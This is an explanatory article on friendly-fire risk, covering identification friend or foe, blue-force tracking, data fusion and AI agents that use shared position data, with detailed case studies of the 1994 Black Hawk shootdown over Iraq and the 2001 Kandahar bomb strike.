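# Falsified friendly positions, identification failures and the risk that AI agents strike their own side

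## How armed forces keep track of their own side

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces. Armed forces guard against it in two main ways. In identification friend or foe (IFF), they send an unidentified craft a coded radio signal that only a friend should be able to answer. In blue-force tracking, named for the blue symbols that mark friendly units on military maps, friendly units report their own positions to a shared map. These positions come mostly from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. Commanders, gunners and pilots have used the shared map for decades, and software built on AI models is starting to use it too. If the map is wrong, people or software may direct fire at friendly forces.

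### How common fratricide is

After the 1991 Gulf War, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technology research office, to study friendly fire. The office's report, *Who Goes There* (1993), counts 148 American combat deaths in that war, 35 of them (24 percent) from friendly fire. Friendly fire also caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal battle casualties (15 percent). These shares looked extraordinary at the time because military writers had long used 2 percent as a rule of thumb.

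The rule of thumb was almost certainly too low. The office went back to the few earlier campaigns whose casualties had been examined closely. James Hopkins, a doctor, recorded the cause of every wound in one battalion in New Georgia and Burma during the Second World War. Friendly fire, not counting weapons accidents, caused 13 percent of the deaths and 14 percent of the wounds. On Bougainville, in the South Pacific, it caused 15 percent of the deaths in a full survey and 24 percent in a smaller set of autopsies. In a survey of nearly 6,000 American casualties in Vietnam, friendly fire could be identified only by the type of weapon. Four types that were almost certainly in American or allied hands accounted for 11 percent of the total. The office put friendly fire at 10 percent or more of losses in the cases with good data.

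These cases cover only a handful of units, several of them fighting in jungle, and nobody chose them to represent a whole war. Each mistake weighed heavily in the 24 percent figure because so few Americans died in 1991. American tank shells also contained depleted uranium, which leaves a detectable trace on whatever it hits, so investigators could prove mistakes that would have gone unnoticed in 1944. The choice of denominator matters a good deal too, since 35 deaths is well under 1 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed.

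For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004) gives a preliminary figure of about 11 percent of 115 American battle deaths from friendly fire. The article says that modern rates look high mostly because so few soldiers die, which is generally accepted. It also says that earlier wars had lower rates than 1991. Older surveys do mostly give rates below the 24 percent of 1991, but still far above 2 percent. The 2003 figure is also uncertain. *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology* (Larkin, 2005), a thesis by a US Air Force major, notes that investigators could not establish whose fire killed ten of the marines who died in a single battle near Nasiriyah. Those ten deaths are almost 9 percent of the 115, so the rate depends heavily on how they are counted.

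Misidentification is only one cause of friendly fire. In a US Army review of 58 ground incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, poor coordination was the main cause in 45 percent and misidentification in 26 percent. A RAND study of 83 mock battles fought with laser-equipped weapons found 18 cases in which a vehicle "killed" a friend. Knowing where the neighbouring friendly unit was would have prevented half of them. Preventing another third would have required knowing the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and only an IFF device would have helped.

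So forces want both methods, though either could in principle prevent fratricide on its own. In one computer simulation of land combat, fratricide disappeared when every shooter had perfect IFF, and also when every shooter had perfect knowledge of positions, but real forces have neither.

### The coded question and answer

An IFF exchange begins with a radar echo, which gives an aircraft's direction and distance but not its nationality. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar, sends a coded query in that direction. If the code is valid, a transponder on the aircraft transmits a coded reply in all directions. The interrogator matches the reply to the direction of its query, and the operator's screen marks that echo as a friend.

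How much the reply proves depends on the code. Mode 1, the oldest relevant format, is unencrypted, so a correct reply is weak evidence that the sender is friendly, because anyone who knows the format can produce one. Mode 4 encrypts the exchange. A transponder ignores queries that lack the right code, and someone without the secret key cannot easily compose a convincing reply. Forces also have to change the codes, or an enemy could record a valid transmission and send it again. According to Aviation Today's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft IFF Mode 5 Mandate Next June* (2019), Mode 4 codes changed once a day. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has stronger encryption and does not depend on that daily change. The US National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO set 30 June 2020 as the date for Mode 5 to replace Mode 4.

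When the key is secure, a correct reply is positive evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't establish what the aircraft is. It may be hostile, a civilian or neutral aircraft without a military transponder, or a friend whose transponder is broken, jammed, loaded with the wrong code or switched off. American pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they switched off their transponders when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query would trigger a reply and give them away. A reply can also be missing because of a fault on the interrogating side. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a 2013 exercise in which the Navy's Aegis shipboard weapon system could not come online at the start because the published instructions for starting its interrogator were wrong.

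The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on how many friendly and hostile aircraft are flying. Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross a missile battery's area, 500 friendly and 500 hostile, and the identification exchange fails for 2 percent of the friendly ones. Ten friendly aircraft and all 500 hostile ones stay silent, so a silent aircraft is almost certainly hostile. If 990 were friendly and 10 hostile, with the same failure rate, about 20 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones would stay silent, and two in three silent aircraft would be friendly. A force that faces few enemy aircraft should therefore treat silence as weaker evidence of hostility than a force under heavy air attack should.

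The rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, determine what a crew may do about an unknown craft. They vary with how much harm a mistake could do. The defenders of an aircraft carrier, where one attacker getting through could do enormous damage, treat an approaching aircraft in wartime as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or harmless. Fighters defending a wide area, with other defences behind them, treat an unknown as possibly friendly until there is evidence against it. In Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020), an industry speaker says a modern fighter crew needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile". IFF can sort craft only into friends and unknowns, so evidence that a craft is hostile has to come from elsewhere, for example from an enemy type of radar signal.

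Caution can also weaken defence. In 1991 no American aircraft were shot down by friendly fire, partly because Patriot missile batteries were under a standing order not to fire at aircraft, but the batteries also contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft.

Mode 5 is designed to reduce the risk that a friend who does not reply is taken for an enemy. It includes a final query before weapons release, which can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. This can protect a friend who has left the transponder on standby by mistake, but not one whose transponder has failed or who has none. In the 2013 exercise, DOT&E found that both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of the final query.

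### Positions on a shared map

In blue-force tracking, each friendly unit reports its identity and position without being asked. A GNSS receiver in a vehicle computes the vehicle's position from the timing of satellite signals. A computer attaches the unit's identity, and a radio sends the report over a ground network or by satellite. A server collects the reports and redistributes them, and every vehicle with the equipment displays the others as blue icons on a digital map.

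Each stage of reporting a position takes time. *Army to upgrade force-tracking system* (Osborn, 2010) describes how, in the first American satellite version, a report went up to a satellite, down to a ground station, on to an operations centre in the United States that sorted the traffic, and then back out to the units in the field. In the 2003 invasion, soldiers saw their own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, while the positions of other friendly units took several minutes to update, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in five minutes. Larkin points out that a commander on the move could therefore look at the screen and wrongly conclude that no friendly vehicle was further forward.

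The second-generation network, Blue Force Tracking 2, passes reports through a ground station without the detour to the United States. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, reports that the map delay fell from as much as five minutes to as little as 10 seconds, in which the same vehicle would cover about 110 metres. Ten seconds is a best case, and the U.S. Army's *Army fields next-generation blue force tracking system* claims a drop from minutes to seconds only "in many cases". This generation is still in use, on more than 100,000 vehicles, aircraft and other platforms, according to *Keeping the force coordinated and ready to act* by Viasat, which supplies the network. The map software that the Army designed for it had to place an icon within 200 metres of the real vehicle, which is accurate enough to show a driver which friendly vehicle is over the hill but too imprecise for approving a bomb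 drop beside it.

A position also has to reach the person about to fire. In 2003 American and allied forces used as many as nine tracking systems, many of which could not exchange data, and pilots mostly learned of friendly positions by voice radio. The usual remedy is Link 16, a military radio network that shares positions, tracks and identities among ships, aircraft and ground units. In an October 2004 trial, US Marines sent the positions of their ground units over Link 16 straight to the cockpit displays of strike aircraft. Late, inaccurate or cluttered position data may still fail to prevent an attack on friends and may even cause one, as Gebara (2006), a US Air Force bomber and attack pilot, notes in *Beyond the Wild Blue-On-Blue*. Given that risk, Gebara is too hopeful in taking the trial as a sign that technology and discipline together could end air-to-ground fratricide altogether.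 Systems on the network can also be incompatible. In the 2013 exercise some command systems received Mode 5 identities but could not pass them directly over Link 16, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. As a result, a shooter elsewhere on the network could lack the proof of a friend that one radar already had.

### Tracks, labels and AI agents

Military software keeps a track for each detected object, a running record of its position, motion and identity. When a radar detects something, the software opens a track and predicts where the object should be at the next sweep. It adds a new detection to the track if the detection is close to the prediction, and opens another track if the detection is far from every prediction. The identity label, such as friend, hostile, neutral or unknown, may come from an IFF reply, a position report, the direction of approach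 or the identity of other objects nearby. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a rule that crews call "guilt by association": if one aircraft in a formation is hostile, they take the others to be hostile as well. The rule is usually right, but when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy, it leads crews to take the friendly fighter for hostile.

Data fusion combines several sources into one estimate of where things are and what they are. It first has to determine whether two reports concern the same object, and a late report can cause it to get this wrong. Suppose a drone's camera detects a friendly vehicle on a road, but the vehicle's latest position report is five minutes old and places it three kilometres back. A program that matches reports within 500 metres will not join the two. It will show a friend on an empty stretch of road and an unidentified vehicle where the friend really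 is. This happens even though nothing has malfunctioned and both reports were accurate when they were made.

Several sources that agree are more reliable than one when their errors are independent. If a map icon, a Link 16 track and a commander's summary all take a unit's position from one GNSS receiver, they will agree even when that receiver is wrong, so their agreement is little evidence that the position is correct. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault corrupts several sources at once.

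The US Army is moving towards much more fusion. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes Next Generation Command and Control, which replaces separate systems for functions such as artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data, and lets units from the single soldier up to the corps run AI applications on it. In a May 2026 exercise covered by DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline next generation command and control* (2026), an infantry division joined sensors, weapons control and airspace management on one such platform. In July the Army declared the system ready to spread across the force, although the general commanding the division that tested it called it "functional but not optimized". The older systems will remain in use for some time, since the tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to Congress's audit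 office, the GAO.

Shared data cures much of what ailed the nine systems of 2003. A correction entered once can reach everybody. So can an error.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that reads data, chooses steps and uses tools to pursue a task, with or without human approval of each step. Fusion software only estimates where an object is, how it is moving and whether it is probably hostile. Depending on its tools, an agent might then request another drone pass, rank the object among possible targets, propose a weapon or draft the order to fire. The Office of Technology Assessment divides an attack into detection, classification, the decision to attack and the attack itself, and argues that correct information at any of these steps can stop a mistake. When one agent handles several steps from the same data, people with different information have fewer chances to object.

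In 1991, a gunner's objection stopped an American tank unit from firing on its own side. The unit was waiting for a second American unit, and radio messages had confirmed that all of the second unit's vehicles were behind it. Two Iraqi tanks crossed its front and it destroyed them. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way, and everything the tank unit knew suggested that they were Iraqi too. Then a gunner noticed in the thermal sight the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were the second unit's scouts, who had reported that they were heading north but were driving west. The gunner could catch the error because the thermal sight did not depend on the position reports. An AI agent could make the same check if it had the thermal image and treated a conflict between the image and the reported positions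 as a reason to stop.

### Four faults in a friendly report

A friendly report, whether an IFF reply or a position on a map, can be missing, stale, misread or forged, and a fix for one of these faults may not fix the others.

When a unit's position goes unreported, its own side may see it as unidentified or assume that nobody is there. Near Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, a Marine air controller did not know that a company of marines had advanced beyond the controller's own position, and directed two A-10 attack aircraft against them. Larkin describes a battalion whose radios were failing among the buildings and overloaded with traffic. The investigators mainly blamed the controller's breach of a standing order about who could approve that kind of attack. Still, a current report of the company's position could have prevented it.

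A position report that was correct when sent goes stale as the unit moves, within seconds for a jet and minutes for a truck. Crews sometimes have to rely on much older information. Gebara estimates that B-2 bomber crews flying from Missouri to Iraq in 2003 had last seen a briefing on friendly ground positions about 24 hours before they dropped their bombs. If they received a new target on the way, they had to ask a headquarters where the friendly troops now were. A map that shows the age of each report helps because users can't tell old positions from new ones if all the icons look the same.

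Misreading occurs when a person or a program takes a true and current report for something else. During the Battle of Britain, Canadian pilots in Hurricane fighters mistook British Blenheims for German Junkers bombers. The Blenheims fired the yellow and red flares that marked them as friends, but some of the pilots took the flares for machine-gun tracer and continued the attack. All three Blenheims were lost. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already expect. They can therefore take even a correct friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. Software can also misread a report, for instance by attaching it to the wrong track.

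An enemy can forge a position report by spoofing, which means sending false signals or data that a system accepts as real. Jamming only blocks real signals or data, so it produces missing reports. A forged report can make an enemy look like a friend, or it can move a friendly unit's icon away from the unit's true position, so the unit loses the icon's protection. Encryption makes it hard to fake a message, but it does much less against false satellite signals. A receiver that accepts those signals computes a wrong position, which the unit's own radio then encrypts and sends as usual, so recipients can verify the sender but not the coordinates.

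Forgery can also lead armed forces to ignore true reports. In January 1945, German tanks waited for an American barrage to begin and then shelled the leading American battalion, which concluded that its own artillery was hitting it and had the barrage stopped. The division later adopted a rule that gunners should finish a planned barrage whatever the forward units reported. The rule defeated the trick, but it also meant that gunners would ignore genuine requests to cease fire, and the office thinks it may have contributed to later fratricides.

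## The 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. No enemy had jammed or forged any signals. Both helicopters carried identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, and an American radar aircraft was receiving their replies during the minutes when the fighters received none.

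The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies had run since 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Fighters patrolled the zone, while Army helicopters carried staff and supplies to Kurdish towns. The crew of an AWACS, a converted airliner with a radar dome on its back, watched the zone from over Turkey and was supposed to tell the fighter pilots what other aircraft were there.

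An Air Force accident board investigated for six weeks. Congress then had the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) check the board's work, and GAO investigators interviewed more than 160 people for *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reconstructs the day in more detail. It draws on both investigations and on books by Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, and Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims.

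### From take-off to missile launch

The Black Hawks flew in from Turkey, and their crews called the AWACS as they entered the zone. A controller labelled their track as a friendly helicopter flight. The helicopters landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, where the Army had a small headquarters. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. The crews radioed that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and Irbil. The controller who took the call did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up.

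Mountains soon hid the helicopters from the AWACS radar, but the software kept moving their symbol across the screen at the last known speed and heading. The surveillance officer put a flashing arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, to point out where the helicopters had last been. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. A few minutes later a controller deleted the helicopters' symbol as well. The senior director later said that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed, because the symbol no longer had a signal behind it, and that they did not want to send a wrong position over the data link to commanders on the ground. The worry about a wrong position was reasonable, but deleting the symbol left nothing on the screen to show that friendly aircraft were in the zone. A symbol marked "last seen here" would have avoided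 both errors.

The two F-15s entered the zone with orders to search it for hostile aircraft before anyone else arrived. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. The pilot sent a Mode 1 query, got no valid reply and reported the contact to the AWACS. A controller answered "clean there", meaning that the AWACS radar showed nothing at that spot. The lead pilot then tried Mode 4, and the display showed a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing for four or five seconds. The pilot reported the contact again, and this time the answer was "hits there", meaning that the AWACS now had a radar return. A controller who had recognised the return as friendly would have said "paint there".

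Another round of queries produced nothing, so the rules of engagement called for a visual identification. The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side of the helicopters and 300 feet above them. The pilot looked for three or four seconds while avoiding the valley walls, making a radio call and pulling out a booklet of silhouettes, and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian-built type that Iraq flew. These Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them look more like Hinds with weapons mounted on their wings. None of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown the tanks. Each helicopter carried six American flags, but when the board had other pilots repeat the passes, they could not see any of the flags or identify the Black Hawks.

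The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman's pass was further away and lasted two or three seconds. The wingman said "Tally two," and later testified that this meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The lead pilot testified to having taken it as confirmation. The two disagreed about whether the call came before or after the lead pilot announced the attack. Each pilot then destroyed one helicopter with one missile, about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

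### What each party knew

The fighter pilots had good reason to expect no friendly aircraft in the zone. Under the airspace rules, none would enter before the fighters had searched it, and nobody had told the pilots that the Army helicopters were exempt. The air tasking order, the daily schedule of flights, listed the Black Hawks but gave their times only "as required". The one-page timeline that pilots strapped to a knee left them out. The mission director on the ground told the lead pilot before take-off that nothing had changed, and an officer on the AWACS repeated this just before the fighters entered the zone.

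The task force's headquarters knew about the flight. Its commander had approved the trip to Irbil the day before, and the destinations reached the joint operations centre that evening, but there was no procedure for passing them to the staff who scheduled and controlled the fighters. One F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopter schedules on its own initiative because its pilots sometimes flew low. Leveson, Allen and Storey write in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the commander flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

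The helicopter crews thought the AWACS was tracking them. They were on a different radio frequency from the fighters, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots report them as unknown. Changing frequency would not have been enough, because the fighters used radios that hop between frequencies to defeat jamming. The fighter pilots would have had to switch to an ordinary mode to talk to the Black Hawks, and Black Hawks were not on the list of aircraft types for which their orders told them to do this.

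The AWACS crew had the best information. Citing the aircraft's recording and the board's report, GAO reports that IFF replies from the helicopters began to arrive about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent over the next three minutes and then continued without a break for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the board president named four officers who had access to this data and found no evidence that they "were aware of, recognized, or responded to" it. Nobody matched the replies to the fighters' two reports. Software, perhaps even an AI agent, could in principle have done this.

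The crew had never worked together before that day. The mission crew commander had flown once in three months and was not currently qualified. The controller responsible for the no-fly zone had never done that job before. Two instructors were aboard to help, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to nap in the rest area. A crew member later testified that one of the instructors had said of the helicopters in the arrival briefing, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them."

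The airborne command element, the commander's representative on the AWACS, also had the authority to call off the fighters and heard the lead pilot's report to the controller. But this officer could not read the AWACS symbols and presumed that the Black Hawks had landed somewhere near the border. Standing orders told pilots to inform the command element whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, and the F-15 pilots did not. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a call would have changed the outcome, which seems right given how little the officer knew. However, a call would have delayed the attack, and the mission director calculated that the fighters had time to fly back to Turkey, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone.

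### The dispute over the codes

Coalition aircraft had two Mode 1 codes that day, one for outside the no-fly zone and one for inside. The Black Hawks used the outside code throughout. The board's president, a major general, concluded that this was why the F-15s received no Mode 1 reply.

The helicopter crews were probably following the orders they had received. Leveson, drawing on Snook's research, writes that for at least two years the electronic copy of the tasking order sent to the Army helicopter base had lacked the instruction to change codes, while the Air Force's printed copy contained it. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code and that nobody had ever objected.

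GAO called the board president's conclusion erroneous. GAO relied on an Air Force task force that had compared the lead pilot's testimony with how the interrogator works. The pilot described four attempts to query the helicopters. With the settings he described for two of them, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever the code. Mode 2 identifies an individual aircraft, and the helicopters were sending the correct Mode 2 codes. The board's report omitted one of those two attempts. The pilot made it at closer range, while the AWACS was receiving replies in both modes at an increasing rate.

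This finding depends on the pilot's memory of the settings. The board's president told GAO that the pilot's statement on the day differed from the testimony nine days later, so it was difficult to establish how many queries there had been. If the pilot misremembered the settings, the wrong code could still explain the missing Mode 1 reply, but not the missing Mode 4 reply, because Mode 4 uses separate codes.

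Nobody has explained the Mode 4 silence. On the day, the lead pilot reported a positive reply in that mode. By the time of the testimony it had become a one-second flicker, which the pilot put down to an "anomaly". The president's opinion offers five possible causes:

- both pilots selected the wrong mode;
- both interrogators mishandled the signals;
- the helicopters had wrongly loaded codes;
- the two helicopters' replies garbled each other;
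- the mountains interrupted the signal.

The Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported the third. In tests after the shootdown, the lead pilot's interrogator worked, but the wingman's could not display Mode 4 test signals. The crash destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other's had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working. The Air Force analysis did not establish why there was no Mode 4 reply, and GAO could not explain it either.

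Whatever its cause, the silence was poor evidence that the helicopters were Iraqi. Leveson quotes an officer who ran the weekly squadron meetings. The officer testified to warning pilots every week that any helicopter they found on radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations, and that terrain or faulty equipment could easily prevent electronic identification. "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong," the officer said. The one-second friendly reply should also have counted for more than the silence that followed it.

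### A chain of errors, or something wider

The board's president attributed the shootdown to "a chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's failure to speak up. An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. The Independent reported the findings in 1994 as a catastrophic series of blunders, all of them "human error". This account of the morning is accurate, and a proper look by either pilot would probably have saved everyone. But the account is less useful for preventing another shootdown, because many of the earlier mistakes had been routine for months or years without hurting anybody.

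Leveson and colleagues start from a safety constraint, which here is that nobody may fire at a friendly aircraft. At each level of command, from the pilots up to the European headquarters, they ask who was supposed to enforce the constraint, what those people believed about the situation, what feedback could have corrected them and who else thought they had the same job. On this view, an accident happens when the whole control structure fails to enforce the constraint, and it need not have a single root cause. Analysts have since taken a similar approach to the 2003 case in which an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado.

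The method, applied to the Black Hawk shootdown, identifies decisions that a list of the day's mistakes would miss. When most of the ground troops left in 1991, the task force abolished the post that coordinated Army helicopters with the Air Force and did not reassign its duties. After that, the Army and Air Force chains of command met only near the top. Nobody updated the operation's plan, and the Air Force changed its codes and radios without making sure the Army could keep up.

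Testimony about the period before the shootdown suggests that the danger went well beyond two pilots. Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that coalition fighters were locking their radars onto them unacceptably often, and had urgently asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown. If the carelessness of two pilots was the main cause, other pilots should seldom have come close to the same mistake. Leveson and colleagues take the testimony from Piper's book, and it doesn't include a count of incidents.

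One weakness of the systems model is that it does not show how much each factor mattered. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over three years without a major accident, under much the same arrangements, so the arrangements alone cannot explain the shootdown. GAO collected evidence about the pilots that fits a simple explanation of human error. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored a command element's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had then told their representative that the command element's word was final. Officials also described an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only kill and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Leveson and colleagues mention the rivalry but regard motives as impossible to establish. In discussing the code dispute, their paper also mistakenly applies GAO's finding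 about Mode 1 to Mode 4, an error Leveson corrects in her later book.

Snook (2002), in *Friendly Fire*, explains the shootdown at several levels, from the pilots to the AWACS crew to the task force, and connects them through "practical drift", the gradual movement of what people do away from written procedures. For example, the procedures required the AWACS controller for flights to and from the zone to hand helicopters over to the controller for the zone itself. Most helicopter trips went only to Zakhu, a few minutes inside the zone, so the crews stopped doing this. The omission was harmless until the Black Hawks flew on to Irbil without ever having spoken to the zone's controller.

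*Friendly Fire* also discusses "the fallacy of social redundancy", the belief that more people watching must mean more safety. On the AWACS crew, for example, the surveillance officer thought surveillance covered only the area south of the 36th parallel, while other controllers thought it covered unknown aircraft everywhere. Each could assume that somebody else was checking the unknown contact.

Leveson disputes parts of this account. Snook emphasizes a broken console, which had forced one controller to move away from the controller for the zone and so prevented them from talking informally. Leveson replies that the controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, and that the one who moved did not know where the Black Hawks were. This objection is convincing, but it does not undermine the idea of drift.

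Drift explains the AWACS crew's behaviour better than the pilots'. Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict, and calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". But the F-15 squadron's own operations officer told GAO that the pilots had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions. The rule that pilots must contact the command element had not been forgotten, since the director of operations had repeated it at a meeting a week before, although GAO could not confirm that either pilot was there. However, the board's legal adviser said that such calls "may not have been common practice", which would be consistent with drift. The pilots' haste probably explains why they fired when they did, and drift and divided command explain why nobody who knew about the helicopters stopped them.

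### What changed afterwards

The military investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty. The Air Force dropped charges of negligent homicide against the wingman. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and in 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff barred them from flying duties for three years.

Commanders began to change procedures within a day. They added the helicopters' flight times to the daily tasking order, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and required every aircraft to pass a Mode 4 check before it entered the zone. They had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades and installed radios that could reach the fighters. AWACS controllers now had to track the helicopters throughout the zone and periodically broadcast their positions to other aircraft.

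The flight times and broadcasts supplied information that the F-15 pilots had lacked. The Mode 4 check was more limited. It could catch a dead transponder or a wrongly loaded code, but it would not have revealed a fault in a fighter's interrogator or prevented a mountain from blocking the reply. These gaps made the new radios more important, because a pilot who got no electronic reply could now ask by voice.

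The Air Force also retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. A special task force concluded that the shootdown did not point to a larger problem in the Air Force. A second team assessed Operation Provide Comfort in October 1995 and made 166 further recommendations.

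## The 2001 Afghanistan strike on a friendly unit's own coordinates

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 bomber dropped a satellite-guided bomb on a hilltop north of Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, where US Army Special Forces and their Afghan allies had set up a headquarters. The bomb killed three Americans and probably more than 20 Afghans. An American air controller on the hilltop had radioed the crew coordinates for a Taliban position that were actually the controller's own. The crew did not misidentify friendly forces by sight, as the F-15 pilots had in 1994 when they mistook friendly helicopters for enemy ones.

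### The morning of the strike

The Special Forces team was escorting Hamid Karzai towards Kandahar, the last Taliban stronghold. That day, a conference in Germany named Karzai, an Afghan politician, as the country's future interim leader. Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, a Special Forces battalion commander who was on the hilltop, described the morning to Frontline, a documentary series on American public television. The Americans had noticed a cave entrance two and a half to three kilometres to the south. Some F-18 crews found it too, aimed lasers at it and dropped two guided bombs, which fell a little short and seemed to do little damage. At about nine o'clock, the air controllers were discussing a heavier weapon, a 2,000-pound JDAM, with the crew of a B-52 overhead.

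A JDAM is an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit attached to its tail. The crew enters a set of coordinates, and the bomb uses GPS to steer itself there, so the B-52 crew needed only the coordinates. The F-18 crews had located the cave themselves, because with a laser-guided bomb somebody has to find the target and hold a laser on it.

A GPS receiver measures only its own position. To get coordinates for a distant target, the user also needs the distance and direction from the receiver to the target. A target at distance *d* and angle *θ* clockwise from north lies *d* cos *θ* north and *d* sin *θ* east of the receiver. Without the distance, the user has only the receiver's own coordinates.

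That is roughly what happened on the hilltop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, published in March 2002. The controller worked out where the enemy was, then changed the batteries in the GPS unit, which automatically displayed its own location after a battery change. The controller radioed those coordinates to the bomber without re-entering the target's. Fox later recalled that the B-52's navigator asked for confirmation, and that the controller read out the same coordinates again.

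The bomb landed at about 9.30 among a group of Afghan fighters, roughly 100 feet from the clinic the Americans were using as their headquarters. Two Americans died at once and a third died later that day, but the controller survived. Flying glass cut Karzai's face in the schoolhouse next door.

### Where the accounts differ

The Pentagon's first count of the dead was too low. At a briefing that day, summarised in *Defense Department Report, December 5*, officials gave three American and five Afghan deaths, and a spokeswoman soon raised the Afghan figure to six. Frontline puts the Afghan figure at 23 or more. Captain Jason Amerine, who led the Special Forces team, told the programme that the latest number was about 27. A wounded bodyguard and one of Karzai's brothers gave the Los Angeles Times a figure of about 25. The chief spokesman for Central Command, the American headquarters running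 the war, did not dispute that figure and said, "We do not have good numbers."

An exact count is probably impossible because there was no official tally of the Afghans and the blast left some of the dead unidentifiable. The higher figures deserve more weight because they come from people who had fought beside the dead or were close to those who had. ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, the official history of Army special operations in the campaign, gives only "at least six".

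The early descriptions of the strike were misleading as well. Officials at the Pentagon briefing said that the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from troops who were in a firefight with the Taliban. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported that it had missed its mark. Both accounts suggest that the bomb was aimed at a nearby enemy and strayed. But Fox told Frontline that it fell about two kilometres short of the cave, and his lower estimate in a later interview was still 1,000 metres. The bomb had accurately hit the coordinates the crew received. ARSOF History compares the strike with one at Dak To in Vietnam, where an errant bomb hit a command post of American paratroopers. Better guidance can prevent errant bombs but could not have prevented this strike, so the comparison obscures the cause.

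Central Command and the Air Force assembled a team to review the strike, as the defence journalist Hunter Keeter reported at the time. The investigation was unfinished when General Tommy Franks, who headed Central Command, spoke to Frontline. He suspected that either the ground team had sent a bad location or the aircraft had released the bomb on bad coordinates. The battery explanation became public in March 2002, when the Washington Post traced the deaths to a dead battery. The Los Angeles Times followed three days later, citing unnamed defence officials.

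Later evidence supports these officials. *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a study by Benjamin Lambeth of RAND, records that Air Force Secretary James Roche singled out the failed battery when admitting to mistakes in the air campaign. ARSOF History gives the same explanation but attributes it to "initial indications". Fox agreed about the battery but said the device was a handheld laser designator, which lost its data when the controller changed the batteries and then gave its own coordinates as a self-test. In either version, a working device replaced the target's position with its own, and the controller did not notice.

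### Authentic data and correct data

Encrypting the controller's message would have kept the Taliban from reading it, and authenticating it would have shown the bomber crew that it came from the controller unaltered. Neither would have revealed that the coordinates were the friendly unit's own. A more precise GPS receiver would only have brought the bomb closer to the controller.

Data are authentic if they come from the stated sender and nobody has changed them. They are correct if what the recipient takes them to mean is true. The controller's coordinates were authentic, accurate and up to date. They would have been correct on a map of friendly positions, and were wrong only because the recipient took them for the enemy's position.

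An enemy can cause a similar error deliberately, with false satellite signals or false entries on a shared map, but nobody on the hilltop was trying to deceive anyone. That probably made the error harder to catch. The crew had little reason to doubt coordinates from a trusted American controller who was in contact with the bomber and could see the ground.

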